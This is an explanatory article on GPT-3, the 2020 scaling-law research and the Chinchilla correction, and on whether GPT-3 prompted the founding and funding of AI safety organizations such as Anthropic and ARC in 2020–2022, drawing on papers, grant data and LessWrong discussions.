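# GPT-3, the Scaling Laws and the AI Safety Organizations Founded in 2020–2022

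## The events of 2020 to 2022 and the people involved

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, presented in May 2020. Between then and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people concerned about severe risks from AI founded Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and several smaller organizations that worked wholly or partly on AI safety. Several developments may have contributed. GPT-3 may have convinced some of the founders that larger language models were a path to powerful AI. Around the same time, OpenAI began to sell a product, part of its senior staff left, and a large new donor appeared.

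### Language models and scaling

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. During training, it receives a very large amount of text split into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to make the next batch slightly better. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The loss is the average error of the predictions, so a lower loss means better predictions.

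A model that predicts the next token can also write, by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. This makes it useful for other tasks, such as translation. If a text consists of English sentences, each followed by its French translation, the most likely continuation after one more English sentence is its translation. Before 2020, engineers usually fine-tuned a model instead, which meant collecting thousands of examples of a task and training the model further on them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues put the examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 of them, and did no further training. They called this few-shot learning. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, and they described the training method as much the same apart from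 the scale.

The GPT-3 team had reason to expect a larger model to perform better. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had reported that a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and its training compute (the total arithmetic used to train it) grow. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger conjecture that enlarging existing kinds of networks is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. A person can accept every curve in the paper and still reject the hypothesis, because a curve for prediction error does not by itself show which abilities will appear at which point along it.

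### Alignment and technical AI safety research

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, though definitions differ over whose intentions count. TIME magazine's introduction to an interview with the researcher Paul Christiano refers to the intentions of a system's creators, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases, refers to those of its users. The two can conflict, since a company may want its chatbot to refuse a customer's request. Under both definitions, the technical difficulty is that people find it hard to write down exactly what they want, and a system that pursues a badly written goal very effectively can do a lot of damage.

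One response is to let people judge results instead of specifying goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a system's responses, and training then pushes the system towards responses predicted to rank highly. Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, was one of the method's main architects. He and his colleagues tried it first on simulated robots and games, then turned to language models at about the time OpenAI trained GPT-1 or, as he told TIME, perhaps a little before. So at least some alignment researchers were already working with language models two generations before GPT-3.

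Technical AI safety research is the wider category. It covers technical work meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, whether through experiments on existing systems or theory about future ones. It excludes policy work, and most of the people who fund and count this research also exclude work on fairness, privacy or the labour market. The boundaries are blurry, especially inside companies where the same engineers make a model more capable and better behaved.

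### Who did the work at the end of 2019, and who paid

At the end of 2019, five institutions stood out in this field, and two of them were companies whose main business was making AI more capable. DeepMind, a Google-owned London laboratory founded in 2010, had a safety team that worked on both current machine learning and hypothetical general AI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, also had a safety team. It had just added a for-profit arm to its nonprofit, and Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in OpenAI.

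The other three depended mostly on donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, was based in Berkeley by 2019. Its researchers worked largely on the mathematics of idealized reasoning agents and, since late 2018, kept most new results private by default. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, which made it the largest organization devoted to alignment alone. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell set up at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, spent about $2 million. Its members stayed closer to mainstream machine learning and studied, among other things, how a system might infer what people want from their behavior. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, a talk he gave as a doctoral student there, Shah described his subject as deep reinforcement learning in environments that involve humans.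 At Oxford, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded in 2005, treated AI as one of several threats to humanity's survival and combined technical work with philosophy and policy.

Besides these five, smaller groups worked on AI safety. Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit with a budget of about $1 million, tested Christiano's idea that people could supervise very capable systems by breaking hard questions into easy ones. By 2019, its staff had begun using GPT-2 in place of some human participants.

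Most of the donated money came from people in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to guide giving and career choices. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which directed the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supported MIRI, CHAI and Ought. In 2019 it also committed $55 million over five years to a new policy institute in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. That year the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn moved his grantmaking to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled smaller donations and backed individuals and small projects. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the median AI safety grant over each funder's whole history at about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000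 for Tallinn's fund and $25,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Most of the money from these three sources came from two fortunes, because Open Philanthropy supplied a large part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the worldwide total for 2019 was only about $40 million. In a field that small, a handful of people could double the budgets within a year because they had changed their minds about AI or because they had more to give.

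### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University publish the scaling laws paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3 and publishes the paper on it |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens an API, a paid interface to its models, to selected users |
| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI announces a licence of GPT-3 to Microsoft |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, is leaving with several colleagues |
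| End of January 2021 | Paul Christiano leaves OpenAI |
| 26 April 2021 | Christiano announces ARC |
| May 2021 | Anthropic announces itself and a first investment of $124 million |
| Later in 2021 | Redwood Research introduces itself publicly |
| February 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX's founder and colleagues launch the FTX Future Fund |
| During 2022 | Smaller groups start work, among them Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety |
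| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund closes |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

For more than a year, only approved users could try GPT-3. In June 2020, OpenAI offered the API, which it described as a general "text in, text out" interface, as a private beta with access on request (OpenAI, 2020). It said it was selling a product partly because it needed revenue. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by the time it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). It later dropped the waiting list and let developers in supported countries sign up directly.

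The departures began seven months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI (2020) credited Amodei with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and reported that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. That project became Anthropic. Christiano left separately. Posting as paulfchristiano (2021), he wrote in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (ARC) that he had spent the months since January planning, resting and doing some theoretical work, and that he was ARC's only member for the moment.

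All ten people who signed the scaling laws paper also signed the GPT-3 paper, which lists 31 authors. Four of the ten, Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, then helped to found Anthropic. They had built GPT-3, and in January 2020 they had already written that they expected larger language models to perform better. They can hardly have learned about scaling from the finished model, whatever effect it had on other people's expectations.

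### The causal claim

People who credit GPT-3 with the founding of the new organizations are treating it as a capability shock, an AI result or release that quickly changes what many people believe AI can do. The evidence may support one of the three parts of this claim without supporting the others.

1. GPT-3 changed beliefs. People concerned about AI risk shortened their timelines (their estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as human-level performance), or came to see language models as the likely route to it.
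2. The changed beliefs led people to found organizations that they would otherwise have founded later, in another form or not at all.
3. The changed beliefs raised budgets, because donors and investors gave more to safety work than they would have given without them.

All the new organizations in the table appeared after GPT-3, as they must have if the claim is true, but several rival explanations fit the same order of events. For example, a researcher who believed in 2021 that powerful AI was coming soon may have believed it since the scaling laws paper, or since GPT-2 in 2019. Only dated statements would show when the belief began.

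GPT-3 and the new organizations may also share a common cause. A conviction that scaling would work could have led the same people to build GPT-3 and, separately, to want a different institution to build its successors. In that case, the model and the company both came from an older belief, and the model need not have led to the company. People could also have left OpenAI over how it should be run, without changing their expectations about AI, and the API and the Microsoft licence had given them something new to dispute. Safety organizations were also being founded before GPT-3, including CHAI in 2016 and Ought in 2018. Estimating GPT-3's effect therefore requires comparing the number of organizations founded after it with the number that would have been founded anyway, which nobody observed.

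The same problem is worse for budgets. The FTX Future Fund brought a major new source of money into the field in February 2022. GPT-3 may have made its founders care more about AI, but the money they gave came from the cryptocurrency market. FTX then collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT came out, so from December 2022 onwards the effects of losing a major donor are hard to separate from those of a far more public advance in AI capabilities.

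Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has a weakness. Test results can show whether GPT-3 continued the trend set by earlier models, though even a trend that continues can surprise people. Essays and forecasts from 2020 and 2021 record what their writers believed before anyone knew what would happen, but they mostly cover the small group who wrote in public. Search and press data add evidence about people outside that group. Founders have explained their own motives, but often years later, when they had an organization to represent. Grant records give exact sums and dates but seldom reasons. Headcounts, usually in full-time equivalents (FTE, a unit in which two half-time workers count as one), come closest to measuring the research effort, but they vary considerably depending on whether an engineer who trains language models at Anthropic counts as a safety researcher.

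## What the scaling laws and GPT-3 measured

Kaplan and colleagues measured how much language models improve with size by training many models, recording each one's loss on text it had not seen, and fitting formulas to the results. Brown and colleagues then trained a model more than a hundred times larger than any of these and reported that the trend had continued.

### How the scaling study worked

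Nearly all the models in the study were Transformers, the network design that OpenAI also used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that other users found the link worthwhile. The collection held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of those tokens for testing.

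The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embeddings, the part of a model that converts tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them. The team also varied the amount of training text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the shape of the network. Shape had little effect, and a network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer design that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

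Loss fell as a power law. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For a model with N parameters, ample text and training that continues until progress nearly stops, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L is the loss in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. The same form fitted loss as a function of the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and of training compute, with an exponent of 0.050 if the developer chooses the best model size for each compute budget. The percentages below follow from the three exponents.

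| What increases | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after multiplying it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

These exponents are so small that halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Despite the small gains, the trend impressed people because it was so regular across six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute.

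Each formula applies only when nothing else is in short supply. If a developer enlarges the model without adding training text, the model eventually starts to overfit, learning peculiarities of that text that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid this.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must train a larger model on less text. The team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Their fit implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

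"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" predicted that its laws would eventually fail. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss must level off above zero. The paper's formulas also contradict each other at a large enough scale, because the formula for compute eventually gives a lower loss than the formula for data allows. The paper estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take about a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, or FLOP.) It offered no theory to explain the laws, and said that without one it was difficult to know when to trust them.

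### What the law implied for GPT-3

GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If data is not limiting, the ratio of their losses should be:

L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

So the law predicts that GPT-3's loss would be about 30% lower than GPT-2's, falling from 2.30 nats to 1.60. At a loss of 2.30 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the actual next token is about 10%. At 1.60 nats, it is about 20%, or twice as high.

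The amount of training data somewhat limited GPT-3. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for models trained on limited text predicts a loss about 6% higher than with unlimited text. That reduces the predicted improvement over GPT-2 from 30% to about 26%.

One published test compares the two models on the Penn Treebank, an old collection made up largely of newspaper articles. Brown and colleagues reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, against 35.8 for GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell about 16%, from 3.58 to 3.02. That is well short of 26%, but it is not a reliable test of the law because the exponent came from web pages. Kaplan and colleagues had found that switching to another kind of text adds a roughly constant amount to the loss, which makes any percentage improvement look smaller.

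### GPT-3 as a test of an earlier prediction

Citing the scaling study, Brown and colleagues trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, to check whether both loss and performance on practical tasks would improve smoothly. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from the Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. The largest model took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

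The loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute, although the team acknowledged that the curve might be bending slightly. GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute at which the earlier formulas were estimated to contradict each other, and the trend still held. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, so GPT-3 did not disprove it.

This result confirmed what the people who built GPT-3 already believed. The paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and with using the scaling laws to guide decisions about size and data. It describes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as an early advocate of scaling up such models.

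A successful test can still make people more confident, and GPT-3 was a test of more than loss. The scaling study had not shown that few-shot learning would improve with size. Brown and colleagues presented this as a plausible hypothesis, and GPT-3 was the first model large enough to test it properly. If the builders were surprised, it was more likely by what the model could do than by its loss.

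Some people outside the two author lists also knew about the scaling work before the public saw GPT-3. The people Kaplan and colleagues thanked for discussions and feedback on drafts included Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. The GPT-3 paper also thanks Christiano for early discussions of language model scaling. The acknowledgements do not show what Christiano or Cotra concluded from the work.

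### What GPT-3 could and could not do

The table gives some of GPT-3's few-shot scores, along with a comparison for each.

| Task | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% | About half for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | Under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% | Under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
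| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0% for the previous best system |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look up documents |
| Analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57% for the average applicant |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another (ANLI, round 3) | 40.2% | About 33% by chance |
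| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | About 51% | 50% by chance |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.4% | Near zero for every smaller model |

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 beat the previous record on the LAMBADA test by 18 percentage points. This was an answer to other researchers, who had noticed that a recent doubling of model size raised the record by only 1.5 points and had argued that further increases of that kind were "not the path forward". Part of GPT-3's gain came from the prompt, whose examples made clear that the answer should be exactly one word.

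GPT-3 could have memorized its arithmetic answers, so the team searched the training text for the test problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit problems and 10% on five-digit problems.

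In another experiment, about 80 people in the United States read news articles of about 200 words, some written by journalists and some by GPT-3. They identified the source correctly 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A similar group was right 86% of the time when a deliberately bad model replaced GPT-3. The articles were so short that readers had little chance to notice contradictions.

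Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent over long passages. It had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It did little better than chance on several reading comprehension tests. On one question-answering test, it scored 29.9%, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 36.6%. It also needed far more training text than a person reads in a lifetime.

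The team could not say how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in a prompt. It may have learned some tasks from the examples, and for others, such as translation, only recognized which of its existing skills to use. A bug in the software meant to remove test questions from the training text also left some of them in, and the team could not afford to train the model again. They compared scores on affected and unaffected questions, found little difference in most cases, and flagged or left out the doubtful results.

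The GPT-3 paper was also more cautious about the future than the scaling hypothesis. It said that scaling up prediction alone was "likely to hit limits" and that other methods, such as learning from human feedback or from images, would probably have to supplement it. It concluded that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" of general language systems.

### Images, video and mathematics

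*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, October 2020) reported similar curves for images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematical problems. Several members of the GPT-3 team worked on the paper, which used the same kind of network, trained to predict each piece of data from the pieces before it. The results mattered because the power laws would be weak evidence about AI in general if they came only from some property of written language.

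Here the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The constant is the part of the loss that remains however large the model becomes, so the curve flattens as the loss approaches it. Henighan and colleagues found that making image models larger still brought gains as this curve flattened. When they fine-tuned models that had learned to generate images to classify photographs, the classification errors continued to fall smoothly with model size.

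This made the scaling hypothesis more plausible, because one method had now produced similar trends in several domains. The evidence came too late to influence the decision to build GPT-3. For all of these tasks, a developer can collect a great deal of data and check the answers, but a system that runs a company or a research program would face many tasks for which developers can't do both.

### Why lower loss does not establish general ability

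The argument from these papers to concern about powerful AI has four steps: loss will keep falling as developers spend more on compute, lower loss will bring new abilities, those abilities will add up to something like general intelligence, and a system with general intelligence may be dangerous. The measurements support the first step over the range that the two teams tested, and they give some support to the second and much less to the others.

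Loss is only loosely related to ability because it is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with addition, so a model can learn to add while its average loss barely changes. The scaling law predicts that going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters reduces the loss by about 18%. Over the same increase in size, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% while accuracy on reversing words stayed near zero, and neither result could have been predicted from the loss curve.

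Scoring may explain part of the jump in arithmetic, because Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 45% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right about 9% of the time. At 93% per digit, it will be right about 80% of the time. A steadier improvement in per-digit accuracy could therefore look like a sudden leap, though going from 45% to 93% is still a large gain. The failure with reversed words probably has a different cause. GPT-3 processes text as tokens that often cover most of a word, so it has no direct access to individual letters.

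Kaplan and colleagues had themselves written that researchers still had to check whether lower loss leads to better performance on useful tasks. They added that smooth improvement might hide qualitative changes, just as economic growth can look steady without revealing the inventions behind it. So a lower loss might bring no important new ability, but an important ability might also arrive without warning, which is one reason a person worried about AI could find the curves alarming.

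Later research has confirmed the gap. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that average loss can follow a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks improves, stalls or gets worse with scale. They trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The forecasts had an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. So abilities are partly predictable, but a good forecast needs much more information than the average loss that people had in 2020.

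The GPT-3 paper discusses ordinary misuse, such as spam, phishing and misinformation, but says little about the severe risks that concern AI safety researchers. The team monitored online forums where people discuss such misuse, consulted professional threat analysts, and judged that the threat was not immediate, though more reliable models could change that. Predicting a catastrophe from a capable language model requires further assumptions about what goals a system might pursue, how much control people would have over it, and what they would let it do, and neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws paper tested them.

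Still, the inference is not unreasonable. GPT-3 improved on a wide range of tasks that nobody had trained it for, as one would expect early on if the scaling hypothesis were true. According to a workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several participants expected the trends to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. This was a judgement, and another informed person could look at the same results and disagree.

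### The 2022 correction and later research

One important part of the scaling study turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind examined again how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and text. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate part of their work, describes the three methods they used: varying the amount of text for a model of fixed size, varying the size for a fixed amount of compute, and fitting a single formula to all the results. The formula was:

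L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no increase in scale can remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little text. Each method led to roughly the same advice, to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about five times larger and about twice as much text.

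To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on about four times as much text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

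The usual rule of thumb from this work is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. By that rule, OpenAI would have made better use of the same compute by training a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Other developers made the same mistake. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes that most large models before Chinchilla were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

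The case for scaling remained as strong after the correction, because loss still fell with compute and a developer who divided the same amount of compute better could get more out of it. But the correction showed that a formula can fit the data very well and still be a poor guide to larger models. It also made parameter counts, which had drawn so much attention to GPT-3, a less useful measure of progress.

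*Chinchilla Scaling* cites evidence that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter can be lower when the text is of higher quality. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now deliberately go far above 20 because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) says a key limitation of existing scaling laws is that they ignore running costs, but it also cites work showing that the loss of such heavily trained models remains predictable.

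Researchers still disagree about why the laws hold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular explanation, that power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss. For example, a few words are very common and many are rare, so a larger model may simply be learning rarer patterns. But *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) describes how a power law can arise during training even when the data has none, from the step in which a model turns its scores into probabilities. The two explanations could lead to different predictions about the effect of better data or a different network.

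*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents in scaling laws are not necessarily universal and that the power-law form may partly result from how researchers fit their curves. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have made the most direct progress on theory so far. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, they wrote that no existing theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model, and they offered the first that does so when data is the limiting factor. It uses two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. The predictions matched their experiments closely, but these used only two datasets, one of simple children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles.

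## What researchers wrote and forecast in 2020 and 2021

GPT-3 greatly changed the expectations of some people who wrote about it in its first eighteen months. Others had already changed their minds over GPT-2 in 2019, and some saw little new in GPT-3. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a website where people concerned about AI risk had been writing since 2009, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

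### Gwern and the scaling hypothesis

Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher, published one of the earliest and longest responses to the GPT-3 paper in his newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020). He turned this into a separate essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and kept revising it. The current version includes notes from as late as 2025, so it doesn't reliably show what he thought in May 2020.

Gwern wrote that GPT-3's results had surprised him. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had trained models larger than GPT-2, and he had taken their results as a sign that the gains were shrinking and that a 100-billion-parameter model might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well over that size, and its loss still followed the scaling curve. He concluded that models with trillions of parameters were feasible, for perhaps $10 million to $100 million each. Few-shot learning impressed him even more, because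 nobody had designed GPT-3 to do it. He thought standard tests missed much of the change and that people should read the model's stories and jokes instead.

Gwern distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The strong version, which he thought OpenAI was betting on, holds that once developers have a network design that can use more compute, they can simply enlarge it and more sophisticated behavior will follow. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, holds that scale matters but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain module by module. In the 2000s he had been highly skeptical of believers in scaling, and by 2020 he admitted that "I was wrong and they were right." But he also wrote that the hypothesis had looked more plausible every year since 2010, and he saw GPT-3 as the latest and largest in a series of reasons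 to revise his view.

Gwern based his argument for the strong version on what prediction requires. A model that predicts text one character at a time first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then grammar. After that, it can improve only by getting harder things right, such as whether someone who died ten sentences ago can still speak. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits of error per character and thought the best models were still more than 0.4 bits worse. He thought closing that gap would require most of what people call reasoning, so small reductions in error could matter a lot.

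He had known this argument for years without finding it convincing. A perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but that didn't mean anyone could build one. Building it might take more text than exists, an impossibly large computer, or a different kind of network. GPT-3 weakened these practical objections.

The *Scaling Hypothesis* essay wrongly describes the drop in loss from GPT-2 (about 3.3) to GPT-3 (1.73) as a halving. The first number is in bits and the second, which comes from Brown and colleagues' formula, is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.30, so the reduction was about 25%, close to what the scaling law had predicted. Gwern also calculated that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss to 1.24, a further 28%. Correcting the units helps his case, because this percentage reduction would be at least as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he knew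 of nobody who could say which abilities would come with it.

### The overhang argument and its failed prediction

In July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, asked in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* whether companies could already afford much more powerful systems than GPT-3. He defined an overhang as a period in which people have the means to build transformative AI but haven't realized it, so progress is sudden once someone does. He feared that the world was in one. Jones was responding to the LessWrong post "Developmental Stages of GPTs", in which the user orthonormal had suggested that GPT-3 at least made a hardware overhang less likely.

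His case was mostly arithmetic. He put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so one of them could plausibly spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger. He then looked for anything that might prevent this:

- **Text.** A model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone hold more words than that.
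- **Chips.** GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. Several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply, and manufacturers could not expand it within months.
- **Networking.** Jones did not know whether engineers could make 500,000 processors work together on one model.
- **The scaling law.** The point at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail was far below what the companies could pay for.

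*Are we in an AI overhang?* concluded that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months."

That did not happen. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern noted that nobody had matched even Microsoft's Turing-NLG, an earlier model with 17 billion parameters. He had already argued in the discussion under Jones's post that Google and DeepMind had the money, hardware and staff, but that their leaders did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's did. The same passage appears in his essay, which confirms that it dates from 2020. If he was right, GPT-3 did not persuade some of the best-informed people in the industry, at least at first.

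Nine months after Jones published his post, a reader asked him about the prediction. Jones called the post "shrill" and said that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within eighteen months of the post, but now thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. He wrote that one of his mistakes was to assume that other people had reacted as strongly as he had. He had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move into AI safety, and he knew of nobody else who had done so, even in circles where he would have expected it.

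This is direct evidence that GPT-3 changed the career of at least one person who later joined Anthropic. It is also evidence against a general rush into the field, because Jones presented himself as an outlier. He could easily have missed people outside his own circle, but he was looking for others like himself and had found none by the spring of 2021.

### How far individual timelines moved

In June 2020, Gwern got access to OpenAI's API and began publishing poems, dialogues and parodies that GPT-3 had written. LessWrong users discussed them, and several described how their timelines had changed.

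One commenter had previously given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years and now gave it the same chance within 10. If the chance is the same every year, the earlier estimate implies about a 16% chance within the first 10 years, so the commenter's estimate for the coming decade had roughly tripled. Another commenter had thought of earlier GPT models as a very advanced version of a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the few words before it. But GPT-3 had inferred that it should write Harry Potter parodies in different styles, which seemed to this commenter either to require some kind of reasoning or to show that imitation could go further than expected without it.

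A third commenter had already moved to about a 20% chance of general AI within 20 years. GPT-3 caused a surge of alarm, but the commenter soon judged the alarm mostly unwarranted, because GPT-3 was about as good as people should have expected from GPT-2. If the commenter shortened their timelines further, it would only mean that they had misjudged GPT-2 the year before.

These statements help isolate GPT-3's influence better than most evidence does, because two of the three writers named it as the reason and one explained which output had persuaded them. The third writer followed GPT-3 closely and felt alarmed, but ended up with roughly the same view as before.

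Even when GPT-3 did change someone's mind, it was not always the only cause. A commenter on Jones's overhang post reported that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June 2020, less than a week after the GPT-3 paper, with a link to Gwern's newsletter. The commenter had read about GPT-3 together with Gwern's interpretation of it. The paper's conclusions about scaling were much more cautious than Gwern's, and someone who had read only the paper might have reacted differently.

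These people were not a representative sample of the field. Someone whose timelines had moved by 30 years had more reason to post about it than someone whose timelines hadn't moved. Many of the users were anonymous and may not have worked on AI, while staff at OpenAI and DeepMind had professional reasons to say little in public. The posts therefore show that large shifts happened and roughly how large some of them were, but not what share of safety researchers shifted or by how much on average.

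### Prosaic alignment

GPT-3 also gave people a reason to reconsider what alignment researchers should work on. Since 2016, Paul Christiano had used the term "prosaic AGI" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that developers might build by scaling up current methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to make such systems do what people intend. If AGI is likely to be prosaic, researchers can start by experimenting on existing models. Those experiments may teach them little if AGI will depend on new ideas, and more abstract theory then looks more useful.

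The commenter with the diary complained that a lot of safety work seemed designed for a hypothetical kind of AI, when developers were building prosaic systems. Another user gave several reasons why a researcher might continue with such work. They might think that aligning prosaic AI is hopeless, and so prefer to prepare for the possibility that general AI takes longer to arrive. Learning new skills might take them too much time. They might still doubt that general AI will be prosaic, or find no project ready for them to join. A researcher could therefore take GPT-3 very seriously and keep the same research agenda, so a count of people who changed their work would understate how many had changed their minds.

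Christiano argued for the experimental approach in October 2020, when he advertised jobs on his team at OpenAI, three months before he left the company. He said GPT-3 was similar enough to prosaic AGI that researchers could work on key alignment problems without relying on conjecture or loose analogies, and he described this work as the real problem rather than practice for it. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, so the company had a commercial interest in a model that tried to help its users instead of just predicting text from the internet.

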